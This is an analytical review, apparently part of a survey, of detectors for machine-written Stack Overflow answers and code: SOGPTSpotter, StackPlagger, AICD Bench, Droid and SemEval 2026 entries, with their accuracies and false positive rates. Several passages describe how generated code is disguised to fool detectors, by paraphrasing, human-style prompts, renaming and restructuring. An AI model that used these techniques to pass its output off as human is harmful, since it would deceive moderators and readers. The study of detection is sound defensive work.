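Ma and colleagues wanted the reference to exaggerate a model's habits, so their prompt specifies formal, structured language and coverage of every aspect of the question, with extra context and examples, in up to 1,000 tokens. It also allows errors and inconsistencies, since earlier studies had found both in model answers.

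Similarity in topic wouldn't help a classifier, because a human answer and a model answer to the same question are about the same thing. *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's answers with the accepted ones for 624 Python and Java questions from 2022. The embeddings of the paired answers had an average similarity of 0.86, where 1 is the maximum, although the embedding model tends to score even unrelated texts at around 0.7. The answers differed more in form. People and GPT-3.5 barely agreed on which questions needed code, with a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance.

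The human answers in that comparison were also longer, averaging about 320 words against about 170 for GPT-3.5, whereas Kabir and colleagues found that human answers were shorter. GPT-3.5's answer was still the longer one for about half of the questions, so a minority of very long human answers must have raised the human average. A reference answer that is always long therefore poorly represents what a generator writes by default, and the network has to learn which differences in form matter.

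The network is a Siamese one, meaning that two copies with identical weights each read one text. One copy turns the reference into an embedding and the other does the same for the suspect answer. Their cosine similarity is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Ma and colleagues trained the network on triplets, each containing a reference, a machine answer and a human answer to the same question. The triplet loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

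loss = mean over all triplets of max(0, *D*(reference, machine) − *D*(reference, human) + 0.6)

*D*(*u*, *v*) = 1 − cos(*u*, *v*)

If, early in training, the machine answer has a similarity of 0.80 to the reference and the human answer 0.50 (invented numbers), their distances are 0.20 and 0.50, and the loss is 0.20 − 0.50 + 0.6 = 0.30. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. Once the similarities are 0.90 and 0.25, the sum is 0.10 − 0.75 + 0.6 = −0.05, which counts as zero, and the triplet no longer changes the weights. The constant 0.6, called the margin, is how much farther from the reference the human answer has to be than the machine answer.

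After training, SOGPTSpotter flags an answer as machine-written if its similarity to the reference is above 0.5. Combined with the margin, this threshold should make the detector miss machine answers more often than it wrongly flags human ones, and it did. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so in any triplet with zero loss the human answer has a similarity of at most 0.4, which is below the threshold. The machine answer can also fall below the threshold. For example, similarities of 0.45 for the machine answer and −0.20 for the human one give zero loss, but the detector would classify both as human.

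Two detectors for code use related ideas. Ye and colleagues have a model rewrite the suspect code and measure how similar the new version is, because rewriting tends to change model-written code less than human-written code. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* uses a model to infer the task from the code, and the method still worked when the researchers deleted all comments. SOGPTSpotter takes the question directly from the forum, so its reference answer doesn't depend on the suspect answer, but someone has to choose which model writes the reference.

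### Results on 600 questions

Ma and colleagues trained SOGPTSpotter on 4,800 of their 6,000 questions, used 600 to decide when to stop training and tested it on the remaining 600. Each test question had one human and one machine answer. SOGPTSpotter reached 97.67 percent accuracy, 98.64 percent precision and 96.67 percent recall, which works out to 20 of the 600 machine answers missed and 8 of the 600 human answers wrongly flagged.

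The table gives the same counts for the other methods, calculated from their published precision and recall. The last column is the precision each method would have if one answer in twenty were machine-written. GLTR is an older tool that uses the rank and probability a language model gives each word. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are general language models that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on the same training questions.

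| Detector | Accuracy | Machine answers missed (of 600) | Human answers flagged (of 600) | Precision at one in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 79.8% | 109 | 133 | 16% |
| GPTZero | 80.3% | 150 | 87 | 21% |
| GLTR | 92.6% | 49 | 40 | 42% |
| GPT-2 | 93.8% | 34 | 41 | 42% |
| BERT | 94.6% | 26 | 39 | 44% |
| RoBERTa | 95.9% | 15 | 35 | 47% |
| SOGPTSpotter with BERT instead of BigBird | 96.3% | 21 | 23 | 57% |
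| SOGPTSpotter without triplet loss | 96.8% | 16 | 23 | 57% |
| SOGPTSpotter | 97.7% | 20 | 8 | 79% |

RoBERTa's accuracy is less than two points below SOGPTSpotter's, but it wrongly flags more than four times as many people. On a site where most answers are human, this matters much more than the few extra machine answers RoBERTa catches. However, SOGPTSpotter's false positive rate is based on only eight errors. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.7 to 2.6 percent, which would put the last figure in the table between 88 and 66 percent. The comparison also leaves out Pangram and the other trained commercial detectors that now do best on prose, so it shows only that SOGPTSpotter beats older methods.

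### Where the gain comes from

BigBird is a language model designed for long texts. An ordinary language model compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. BigBird compares each token only with its neighbours, a few random tokens and a small set of tokens that are compared with every token, so the work grows in proportion to the length. BERT processes only the first 512 tokens of a text. When Ma and colleagues replaced BigBird with BERT, most of the errors were on posts longer than that.

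The SOGPTSpotter paper does not test a version without the reference answer, but its results allow a rough estimate of how much the reference helps. BERT made about 65 errors as a plain classifier and 44 inside the Siamese network, where it could compare each answer with a reference. Replacing BERT with BigBird in that network reduced the errors to 28. BigBird was not tested as a plain classifier, so part of SOGPTSpotter's lead over RoBERTa may come from processing long answers in full.

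In the other ablation, Ma and colleagues replaced the triplet loss with a contrastive loss, which learns from one pair of texts at a time. This version struggled with machine-written answers containing fillers such as "um" and "you know", which the full system classified correctly. The researchers had added those fillers themselves. Highly rated human answers on Stack Overflow seldom contain "um", so the full network may have learned that fillers indicate a machine. That would raise its score on this test set but would not help it on real posts, where fillers, if they indicate anything, suggest a human author.

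### Short answers, code-heavy answers and altered text

Every detector in the comparison did better on longer answers, and SOGPTSpotter led at every length from under 50 tokens to over 300. Ma and colleagues give two short examples that only SOGPTSpotter classified correctly. One is a human answer of a few dozen words about adding a start script to a project's configuration file. The other is a ChatGPT answer with a few lines of Python that turn a list of categories into columns of zeros and ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that the reference helps with short answers by adding information the answers lack.

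Short answers still caused some of the classifier's errors. Ma and colleagues cite ChatGPT's answer to a question about sending a file from an ASP.NET Core web server as the kind that can pass as human. The answer named the right property and added one sentence about what the property does.

Their other difficult case is a human answer that is mostly code. Someone asked how to add a shadow to an oval shape in Flutter, a toolkit for building apps, and a person replied with one short sentence and a long custom class. Ma and colleagues think that SOGPTSpotter may mistake the unnatural language patterns of code for a model's writing. Given the method, another possible explanation is that the human answer was close to the reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo. Flutter requires every class of this kind to define the same two methods, so if GPT-4 Turbo also proposed a custom class, its code would share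 much of its structure with the person's.

Ma and colleagues altered the machine answers automatically with three methods that replaced synonyms, changed words at random or paraphrased the text. SOGPTSpotter's F1 fell from 97.6 to between 94.4 and 95.9, while RoBERTa's fell from 95.9 to between 89.9 and 92.3. The methods date from 2018 and 2019, so the result is weak evidence of how well either detector would handle text rewritten by a current model.

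The SOGPTSpotter paper attributes the detector's robustness to the reference answer, since an altered answer keeps its core meaning and so stays close to the reference. But Xu and colleagues' 2023 comparison found that human answers have much the same meaning too, and the network still tells human and model answers apart. A more plausible explanation is that GPT-4 Turbo, asked the same question twice, will often recommend the same function or library, while a person may choose a different one. Rewording an answer doesn't change its recommendation. If SOGPTSpotter relies on matching recommendations, it will tend to flag people who give the standard solution and miss models that prefer another.

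### How the test data could mislead

Ma and colleagues stripped HTML tags and extra whitespace from the human posts but describe no such cleaning for the machine answers. GPT-4 Turbo normally formats its text with asterisks, backticks and numbered lines. If those marks stayed in, the network could have learned to recognise them, and cleaning a live post the same way as the human examples would remove that cue.

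SOGPTSpotter wrongly flagged 1.3 percent of human answers in the laboratory, but in a later field study it flagged only 146 of 50,000 recent Stack Overflow answers, or 0.3 percent. Its laboratory false positive rate and recall therefore cannot be assumed to hold for live posts. Leftover formatting is one possible reason for the difference.

The 1.3 percent rate is for accepted answers that high-reputation contributors wrote between 2019 and 2021. The test did not measure the rate for new contributors, second-language writers, or people whose writing has changed since ChatGPT's release.

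The age of the questions probably made detection slightly harder. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ran well past 2021 and very likely included many of the accepted answers, so the model may have partly reproduced them. Xu and colleagues had used questions from 2022 to avoid this problem with GPT-3.5, whose training data then ended in September 2021.

The prompts probably made detection easier. The step-by-step prompt told GPT-4 Turbo to restate the question and finish with a comprehensive summary, two of the features that distinguished GPT-3.5's answers, and the experienced-developer prompt asked for a comprehensive and insightful answer. Someone who pastes in a question and copies the reply gives no such instructions. The random length limits, from 20 to 1,000 tokens, matched the range of human answer lengths but not their distribution, so the network could still have used length as a cue.

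### Other models and other sites

Ma and colleagues ran two further tests without retraining SOGPTSpotter. In the first, ChatGPT answered 100 questions from each of three other Stack Exchange sites, covering mathematics, electronics and Bitcoin. In the second, three other models answered 100 questions from the Stack Overflow test set.

| Test | SOGPTSpotter (F1) | RoBERTa (F1) | GPTZero (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
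| Stack Overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 97.6 | 95.9 | 79.2 |
| Mathematics | 94.5 | 92.0 | 81.0 |
| Electronics | 93.5 | 90.6 | 78.9 |
| Bitcoin | 92.5 | 89.4 | 78.4 |
| Stack Overflow, Llama 3 | 93.0 | 88.7 | 78.3 |
| Stack Overflow, Claude 3 Sonnet | 91.2 | 87.0 | 76.6 |
| Stack Overflow, Gemini Flash | 92.5 | 90.6 | 79.6 |

An F1 between 91 and 95 on 200 answers means roughly 11 to 18 errors, or 5 to 9 percent, which is two to four times the 2.3 percent error rate on the original test. Each row covers so few answers that the order of the three sites, or of the three models, could be chance. GPTZero's scores hardly changed because Ma and colleagues had not fine-tuned it on Stack Overflow, so it had no advantage on that site.

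They attribute the better result on mathematics to its formulas, which somewhat resemble the writing on Stack Overflow, and the worse result on electronics to circuit diagrams, which a text-only detector cannot process. All three sites belong to the same network, share a voting system and have similar conventions, so these are mild tests of how well the detector generalizes. The tests don't measure its performance on Reddit threads or GitHub discussions.

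The tests on other models have a more serious limitation. The same model wrote both the answers and the references, whether it was Claude, Llama or Gemini, as though the moderator already knew which model to suspect. The tests show that the trained network can compare two texts from a model absent from its training data, but not how well it works when, for example, GPT-4 Turbo writes the reference and the poster used Claude. A moderator would usually face that kind of mismatch. RoBERTa was not given any information about which model to suspect, so its larger drops in performance are not a fair measure of the benefit of the reference method.

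A moderator could generate a reference from each of several models and flag an answer that is close to any of them, but this would flag more human answers by mistake. If comparison with each of four references wrongly flagged 1.3 percent of human answers, the combined rate could reach 5.3 percent. If one answer in twenty were machine-written, precision would fall from 79 to about 49 percent, close to RoBERTa's without any reference.

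Plain classifiers sometimes carry over well to new models. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers to general questions, using answers from five open models that the detectors had never seen. Changing the kind of question hurt detection more than changing the model. RoBERTa's AUROC was between 0.976 and 0.993 on the same collection of questions. On a second collection, DeBERTa, a related language model, fell to between 0.50 and 0.61, about the level of guessing, while another, ELECTRA, scored between 0.91 and 0.97.

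None of those questions came from a programming site, and AUROC, unlike F1, does not depend on the threshold. RoBERTa's losses in Ma and colleagues' test may come partly from a threshold that no longer suited the data. If so, some recent answers of known origin would be enough to reset it, which would take far less work than creating a new reference for every question.

### StackPlagger and the code alone

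Swaraj and colleagues collected 1,750 Python and 1,750 Java questions, each with many votes and an accepted answer, and had GPT-4o mini answer them, producing 3,500 pairs of human and machine code. They chose that model because it was free and therefore likely to be used by many posters.

The classifier combines two descriptions of each snippet. The first is an embedding from a language model trained on source code. Swaraj and colleagues tried CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and UniXcoder, fine-tuning each to separate human from machine code and then taking the output of the layer just before its final decision. The second is a set of lexical, layout and syntactic features like those of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, minus the ones that did not suit both languages. They joined the two and trained several ordinary classifiers on the result. Their main results come from a random forest.

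They held back 500 questions for the test. They used GPT-4o mini's ordinary answers to these questions and had it answer them again under nine instructions to write more like a person. The published results cover eight of the nine resulting sets of answers. The figures below are accuracies on balanced sets, each averaged over five training runs.

| Code model | Ordinary answers: embeddings only | With features | Average of eight human-styled sets: embeddings only | With features | Hardest set: embeddings only | With features |
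|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| CodeT5+ | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| UniXcoder | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The stylometric features helped in all 27 comparisons, by two to four points each time, which is good evidence that embeddings from code models miss some information about style. The results don't support Swaraj and colleagues' claim that the features also make detection more resilient to disguise. Between the ordinary answers and the hardest set, CodeBERT lost 22 points, UniXcoder lost 16 and CodeT5+ lost 14, with or without the features.

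Every test set contains the same 500 human snippets, so any loss of accuracy comes entirely from missed machine code. On a balanced set, each point of accuracy lost means two points of recall lost. The accuracy of UniXcoder with features fell from 0.90 to 0.74, so its recall must have fallen by about 32 points. If it started by classifying 90 percent of both groups correctly, it caught only about 58 percent of the machine code in the hardest set. If one answer in twenty were machine-written, its precision would then be about 32 percent on ordinary answers and 23 percent on the hardest ones.

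A companion paper, *Detecting Adversarial Prompted AI-Generated Code on Stack Overflow* (2025), takes the same approach with a dataset of the same size and design. It concludes that existing models do well on ordinary answers but fail on the human-styled ones. On the hardest set, CodeBERT was right 58 percent of the time and UniXcoder 71 percent, so "fail" is fair for CodeBERT but too strong for UniXcoder.

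*Is this Snippet Written by ChatGPT?* (2023) introduced GPTSniffer, a classifier built on CodeBERT, which classified 99 of 100 snippets correctly, while OpenAI's text classifier classified 61 correctly. The same approach reached only 0.80 on Stack Overflow code in Swaraj and colleagues' test, before any attempt at disguise. The drop could be due to the change of generator, from ChatGPT in 2023 to GPT-4o mini, or to the change to forum snippets. The 2023 test is also likely to have overstated GPTSniffer's accuracy, because it used only 100 snippets from the same source as the training data.

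StackPlagger is available as a Chrome extension. It checks whether the question has a Python or Java tag, sends each code block in the answers to a server, and displays a confidence score beside the block. On a site with few machine-written answers, that score would probably overstate the chance that a model wrote the block.

### Whether the prose or the code carries the signal

SOGPTSpotter seems to rely mostly on prose, since it has trouble with answers that contain little of it. The two systems' accuracies are consistent with this, at almost 98 percent for whole answers and at most 90 percent for code alone. However, those figures come from different questions, generators and classifiers, and the errors may have other causes. Removing extra whitespace damages the layout of code but hardly affects prose, so SOGPTSpotter may be weak on code partly because its human examples contained damaged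 code. The amount of code may also be a cue, since people and GPT-3.5 often differed in when they included any.

Older results are consistent with the idea that prose alone can be enough to detect model-written answers. The fine-tuned classifier in *Evaluating AIGC Detectors on Code Content* made few errors on Stack Overflow answers. If all of those answers were prose only, like the ones shown to developers, the classifier didn't need code to reach a low error rate, at least on answers from GPT-3.5.

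No study appears to have scored the prose and the code of the same Stack Overflow answers separately. Two studies come close. *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) had a language model judge students' written answers and their programming exercises. It removed the explanations from the model's programming answers because the students had submitted only code. The written and programming tasks were different exercises, so the study compares prose with code across tasks rather than within one answer. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) applied detectors to code and to comments in software projects, but it could not measure accuracy because the researchers had no record of which code a model had written.

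Researchers could use existing datasets to test directly how much a classifier relies on the prose and how much on the code. They could run one classifier on each answer's prose alone, its code alone and both together, then compare the errors at the same false positive rate. They could also pair a person's explanation with a model's code, and the reverse, to see which half determines the classification. These pairs would also resemble many mixed answers, since someone who lets a model write the code may still explain it in their own words.

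## Tests on models, programming languages and kinds of code not seen in training

The classifiers in the previous section were trained on Stack Overflow answers and mostly tested on questions from the same site. Real posts can differ from the training data in generator, programming language or domain (the kind of code or site a sample comes from). Most experiments on these differences use code without prose. A new generator or language usually lowers a detector's accuracy somewhat, while a new domain can make the detector useless.

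### One classifier for ten languages

The most hopeful result comes from *Is This You, LLM?*, in which a single classifier told human code from machine code in ten programming languages with an average accuracy of 84.1 percent. The dataset has 121,247 snippets. The human code came from Rosetta Code, where volunteers solve the same small tasks in as many languages as possible. The open code model StarCoder2 produced the machine code by translating human solutions from one of the ten languages into another. Accuracy ranged from 79 percent for Python and JavaScript to 89 percent for Go, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across languages.

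All ten languages were in the training data, so the "across languages" result does not show that the classifier works on languages it was not trained on. Its accuracy is also too low for a site with few machine-written answers. If its error rate is the same on human and machine code, and one answer in twenty is machine-written, only about 22 percent of the answers it flags would be machine-written.

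The researchers also trained classifiers on single languages and tested three of them on the other nine languages. The Python classifier correctly labeled 94 percent of the Python snippets, 91 percent of the Ruby and 90 percent of the JavaScript, but only 58 to 63 percent of the C#, Go and Java. The C++ classifier scored between 86 and 91 percent on eight other languages but 24 percent on Kotlin, far worse than guessing.

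The cause is probably the language that StarCoder2 translated from, rather than Kotlin itself. In the data for these three classifiers and their tests, StarCoder2 had translated all the machine-written code from Kotlin, except in the Kotlin test, where it had translated from Go. When the researchers kept the programming language the same and changed only the language that StarCoder2 translated from, accuracy fell by about 18 points on average. The classifiers had partly learned to recognize translations from Kotlin, which would be little help with forum answers.

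The ten-language classifier was trained on translations from many languages, so it should depend less on any one of them. The researchers tested it, without further training, on the Python dataset of Oedingen and colleagues, whose machine code came from ChatGPT. It classified 72.8 percent of the snippets correctly, about 6 points lower than on its own Python test. A classifier trained on the ChatGPT data had reached about 98 percent. The test changed the generator, the prompts and the human authors, but not the language.

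### Four settings in AICD Bench

*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) makes the changes between training and test data harder and measures them separately. It contains about 2 million code samples in nine programming languages, written by people and 77 generators. Its three tasks are telling human code from machine code, naming the family of models that wrote a sample, and separating human, machine, mixed and disguised code.

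For the first task, the detectors were trained on 500,000 C++, Java and Python solutions to algorithmic problems like those in programming contests. The million test samples also include other languages, such as Go, PHP, C# and JavaScript, and two other domains, research code and general-purpose software. The table shows the macro-F1 in each setting, averaged over all the detectors.

| | Familiar language | New language |
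|---|---|---|
| Familiar domain (contest code) | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| New domain (research code and general software) | 0.20 | 0.21 |

A new language lowered the average score by 0.21, and a new domain lowered it by 0.43. When the domain was new, changing the language as well made no further difference. Scores varied widely around the average of 0.63. On familiar material, the neural classifiers recognised machine-generated code almost perfectly while some simpler detectors did badly, so the neural classifiers' scores fell further than the averages suggest.

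Orel and colleagues attribute the effect of domain to differences in coding conventions. For example, research code often has long explanatory comments, whereas contest solutions have very few. A detector trained only on contest code may therefore misclassify researchers' heavily commented code as model-written.

### How a trained detector can score below guessing

Over the whole test, every detector trained on the data scored below random guessing, which had a macro-F1 of 0.46. The best detector, a support vector machine (a simple classifier that gives each word a weight), scored 0.43. The neural classifiers scored between 0.26 and 0.34.

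These scores are more plausible than they look because the test set is unbalanced. A baseline that always chose the more common class scored 0.438, which implies that that class makes up about 78 percent of the samples. The detectors' errors indicate that it is the human class. The table shows what four hypothetical detectors would score on 780 human and 220 machine samples.

| Detector | F1, human class | F1, machine class | Macro-F1 |
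|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Calls everything human | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Calls everything machine-written | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Flags 95% of machine code and 85% of human code | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

The last detector can partly distinguish machine code from human code, since it flags machine code more often, but it scores well below random guessing. Its cut-off suited contest code, and it misclassifies most human code of other kinds as machine-written. The neural classifiers' scores are about what such a detector would get.

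An analysis of which tokens drove the predictions supports this explanation. The neural classifiers relied too much on the standard openings of contest programs, such as `#include` and `class Solution`. Explanatory words such as "summary", and even the `//` that starts a comment in many languages, often led them to wrongly predict machine authorship.

Models with no training on the benchmark did better than all the trained detectors. Orel and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a person or an AI had written each piece of code in a 5 percent sample of the test data. It scored 0.57, and 0.62 with a longer prompt that listed cues such as naming, comments and type annotations. With the longer prompt, the score of Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, fell from 0.58 to 0.55.

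### Syntax trees, names and the human code that every detector flagged

Detectors that used syntax-tree features did worst. All six, with or without word features, scored 0.180, the same as a detector that calls everything machine-written. The features included the depth of the tree, the numbers of loops and functions, the share of empty lines and estimates of complexity. Research code and production software are built so differently from contest solutions that their feature values probably fell outside the range the classifiers had seen. Adding tree features to logistic regression, another simple classifier, lowered its score from 0.37 with word features alone to 0.18.

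Syntactic features are unaffected by automatic formatting, which makes them attractive in theory, but they do not transfer to code written for a different purpose. A contest solution reads input, computes and prints, and its syntax tree has that shape whether a person or a model wrote it.

The word features counted single words and runs of two or three words, giving less weight to those that are common everywhere. Among the features that most influenced the support vector machine, Orel and colleagues found that names such as `answer`, `output`, `result` and `index` suggested a model had written the code, while `li`, `nums`, `pos` and `cur` suggested a person had. Programmers can use these names in PHP as well as in Python, so the cue can carry over to a new language.

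That explanation is plausible, but the score is weak evidence for it. A detector that labels every sample human scores 0.438, slightly more than the support vector machine's 0.431. The support vector machine may have beaten the neural classifiers mainly because it labeled more samples human, on a test where most samples are human. An AUROC would show whether names ranked the samples better.

Orel and colleagues also found that the samples every detector got wrong were all written by humans. They conclude that machine code shares recognisable habits, while human code is too varied for the training data to cover. If the analysis included the detectors that called everything machine-written, those detectors would have got every machine sample right, which may explain part of the asymmetry.

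One example is a contest program of a few lines that reads a word and a number and prints "yes" or "no". Another, two lines long, reads a list of numbers and pairs them up. Orel and colleagues suggest that such code is too short to give a detector enough information. They also found that detectors often mistook human boilerplate, the standard code that many programs repeat, for a model's work. Boilerplate is common in models' training data, so models write it too.

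### New generators in CodeMirage, new domains in Droid

Other benchmarks gave much better results. For *CodeMirage*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 human-written files in ten languages from a GitHub collection made in May 2022. Ten models from six companies, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each summarised every file and then wrote a new one from the summary. The researchers rejected new files that shared too much wording with the original, and required them to be about as long as the original so that detectors could not use length as a cue.

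They then trained each detector on one generator and tested it on the other nine. According to *AICD Bench*, fine-tuned classifiers such as CodeT5+ still had an F1 above 0.80 on generators they had not seen. Their performance fell more than that of other kinds of detector when the generator changed, but they remained the best. Syntax trees, which failed in *AICD Bench*, were slightly better than raw code in this test as the input to an embedding model, because the domain had not changed and the code's structure was still related to its authorship in the same way.

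Guo and colleagues did not test languages missing from the training data. They argue that a program can easily recognise a file's language, so one can train a separate detector for each. That is reasonable on Stack Overflow, where tags usually name the language.

Detectors averaged an F1 of about 0.65 to 0.70 on code from a generator not seen in training when a model had also rewritten that code to look human, by renaming variables, changing the layout and restructuring loops. Flagging every file would give about the same F1, 0.67, because each test had equal numbers of human and machine files. When Guo and colleagues allowed only 1 percent of human files to be wrongly flagged, the recall of every detector dropped sharply, and they judged all the detectors impractical for uses that need few false alarms.

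Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest experiment on domains for *Droid*, a dataset of more than a million samples from 43 generators, which *AICD Bench* builds on. They trained the same neural classifier on one domain at a time and tested it on all three. The scores are weighted F1 in percent, the average of the F1 scores for the human and machine classes, weighted by class size.

| Training data | General software | Contest code | Research and data science |
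|---|---|---|---|
| General software only | 99 | 54 | 76 |
| Contest code only | 50 | 98 | 61 |
| Research and data science only | 47 | 48 | 73 |
| All three | 99 | 98 | 88 |

They repeated the experiment with one programming language at a time. A classifier averaged 86 on languages not in its training data, but 56 on domains not in its training data. Transfer worked best between languages with similar syntax, and a classifier trained on C++ and C scored 97 on Java and C#. Classifiers trained on other languages did worst on Python, scoring between 69 and 76.

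The benchmarks therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest. *CodeMirage* changed only the generator, and good classifiers mostly still performed well. *Droid* found a moderate loss from a new language and a severe one from a new domain. *AICD Bench* also had its worst scores when the domain changed, but its test set was mostly human-written, so false alarms lowered its macro-F1 much more than they would lower an F1 computed on equal numbers of human and machine samples. The last row of the table suggests that including the domain in the training data would help.

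### The SemEval competition

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in which research teams build systems for the same data. Task 13 in 2026 set almost the same problem as the first task of *AICD Bench*. Teams trained their systems on contest code in C++, Java and Python, and the test data added five more languages and code from the research and production domains. The organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned CodeBERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.31.

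Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, put each snippet into a prompt asking whether the code is machine-generated, and trained a large language model to answer with a single 0 or 1. They kept training to a minimum, going through the data once and making small adjustments. They also took equal numbers of human and machine samples from each language. Because Python made up 91 percent of the 500,000 samples, this left only about 55,000 for training. Longer or more aggressive training raised the score on familiar code but lowered it on unfamiliar code.

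Model size also mattered. A version with 8 billion parameters scored 0.99 on familiar code but 0.45 on the test, hardly better than before training. The largest version, with 72 billion, scored above 0.99 on familiar code and 0.79 on the test. A detector's score on familiar code was therefore almost useless for predicting how it would do elsewhere.

Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 as an ordinary classifier. It had a macro-F1 of 0.48 with the usual cut-off of 0.5. When they flagged a snippet only if the classifier gave the machine class a probability of 1.0, the score rose to 0.70 without any change to the model. This is strong evidence that much of the failure on unfamiliar code comes from the cut-off. However, the organisers let them use a small sample of the test data to choose the best version of each model, and someone facing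 a new kind of code may have no such sample.

The stylometric entry, *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, began with about 30 features and kept two, the share of lines that are comments and the share of words in comments that are verbs. A two-level decision tree scored 0.66, and two added rules raised this to 0.67.

| Entry | Method | Macro-F1 on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | Fine-tuned CodeBERT | 0.31 |
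| *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva* | Two comment features and two rules | 0.67 |
| Skurla and colleagues | Gemma 3, usual cut-off | 0.48 |
| Skurla and colleagues | Gemma 3, raised cut-off | 0.70 |
| Berdichevsky and colleagues | Qwen3, official entry | 0.73 |
| Berdichevsky and colleagues | Qwen2.5, best run | 0.79 |

Two features measuring comments did nearly as well as a model with 27 billion parameters. They did far better than embeddings from three code models, which scored between 0.95 and 0.98 on familiar code but between 0.25 and 0.49 on a sample of the test. Simple features are less prone to overfitting to contest code. But how much a model comments its code depends heavily on the prompt, so these features may have worked partly because of the prompts used to build this dataset.

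The two rules would be less useful on a forum, where someone pasting code into an answer would probably notice and delete the lines that trigger them. One rule flags a snippet if a line contains only the name of a language, such as "python". Such lines are left over from the formatting of chat replies and appeared in about 5,000 of the 500,000 training samples. The other rule flags a snippet if more than 30 percent of its lines read like ordinary language. In the training data, it caught about 10 percent of the machine samples and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the human ones.

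The published scores from the competition are not all comparable. Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026), in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report that the score of a fine-tuned CodeBERT fell from 0.99 to 0.35 on unseen languages and domains. The 0.35 is the F1 of the machine class, not a macro-F1, because it equals the harmonic mean of the reported recall (0.88) and precision (0.22). If 22 percent of the test samples were machine-written, as in *AICD Bench*, a precision of 0.22 means that the samples the detector flagged were no more likely to be machine-written than the rest.

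Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report a much better 0.845. They trained the code model UniXcoder to give the same answer when they replaced every name, string and number with a placeholder, so that it could not rely on vocabulary. But their per-class figures imply about equal numbers of human and machine samples, and Skurla and colleagues note that the organisers had not released the labels of the official test. The 0.845 probably comes from a different sample, so it does not belong in the table.

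### Naming the model that wrote the code

Knowing which model wrote an answer would help a detector such as SOGPTSpotter, whose reference answer works best if it comes from the model the poster used. A site that bans all language-model answers does not need this information. The benchmarks mostly test whether a detector can identify the model family, such as Qwen or Gemini, because there are too many individual models to list.

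| Source | Choices | Best macro-F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AICD Bench* | Human and 11 families | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Skurla and colleagues, SemEval | Human and 10 families | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Chauhan and Nur, SemEval | Human and 10 families | 0.35, on validation data | 0.09 |

Accuracy is misleading in this task. Chauhan and Nur trained a plain CodeBERT that was right 88.4 percent of the time but had a macro-F1 of 0.086, because 88.4 percent of their samples were human-written and the classifier labeled almost every sample human. When they gave errors on the rare families more weight in training, macro-F1 rose to 0.345 and accuracy fell to 78.7 percent.

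The best classifier in *AICD Bench* was ModernBERT, a recent language model of the same type as BERT. It recognised almost all the human code and 81 percent of the OpenAI code. It did much worse on the other families, and its errors often reflected where the models came from. It labelled more than half of the Gemini samples as Gemma, another Google family, and 48 percent of the StarCoder samples as human. Orel and colleagues think it mistook StarCoder code for human code because the StarCoder models learned mainly from human open-source code and include several trained only to complete text, not to follow instructions.

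The classifier did well on OpenAI because that class contained only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which gave it little variety to learn. Every other family covered at least four models, and Llama and Qwen each covered a dozen or more. Generators missing from the training data were much harder to attribute, even when the data included other models from the same family. Macro-F1 averaged 0.15 across all detectors for known generators and 0.05 for new ones. An "OpenAI" verdict from such a classifier means that the code resembles GPT-4o's, and code from a later OpenAI model might not.

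### Mixed and disguised code

The third task in *AICD Bench* is to sort code into four classes: human, machine, mixed (written by a person, then completed or rewritten by a model) and disguised (written by models that researchers had prompted or trained to write like people). ModernBERT again did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.20 for guessing. Neural classifiers scored above 0.71 on samples from sources seen in training and below 0.25 on samples from new ones.

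ModernBERT recognised only 39 percent of the mixed samples and classified 58 percent as fully machine-written. Many of these came from a collection in which Llama 3.3 had rewritten whole human programs, so that label is defensible, since a complete rewrite may leave little of the person's style. Skurla and colleagues' system had the same problem in the SemEval version of the task. It scored 0.69 overall and did worst on mixed code, which it mainly confused with machine-written code.

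For a moderator, the more practical question may be whether a model was involved at all. If we count every verdict except "human" as a yes, ModernBERT flagged between 93 and 98 percent of each kind of machine-involved code, but also 23 percent of the human samples. At those rates, if a model had been involved in one answer in twenty, only about 18 percent of the flagged answers would be flagged correctly.

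Forum answers could be especially prone to this error. The strongest signs of mixed code were changes of style within a sample, such as documentation next to code, or web addresses and shell commands among program lines. A person who quotes the asker's function, adds a corrected line and shows the command to run it produces the same pattern.

Detectors handle disguised output better if their training data included similar samples. In *Droid*, half the disguised samples came from prompts that told a model to write like a human, and half from models that the researchers had trained to prefer human-looking code. GPTZero caught 10 percent of them, and Fast-DetectGPT caught 48 percent. The researchers' own classifier, which had disguised samples in its training data, caught 92 percent and still recognised at least 93 percent of the human code. Swaraj and colleagues' Stack Overflow classifier lost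 about a third of its recall on answers in a human style. Training it on such answers might recover some of that recall, but training data cannot include disguises that have not appeared yet.

### What is missing for forum answers

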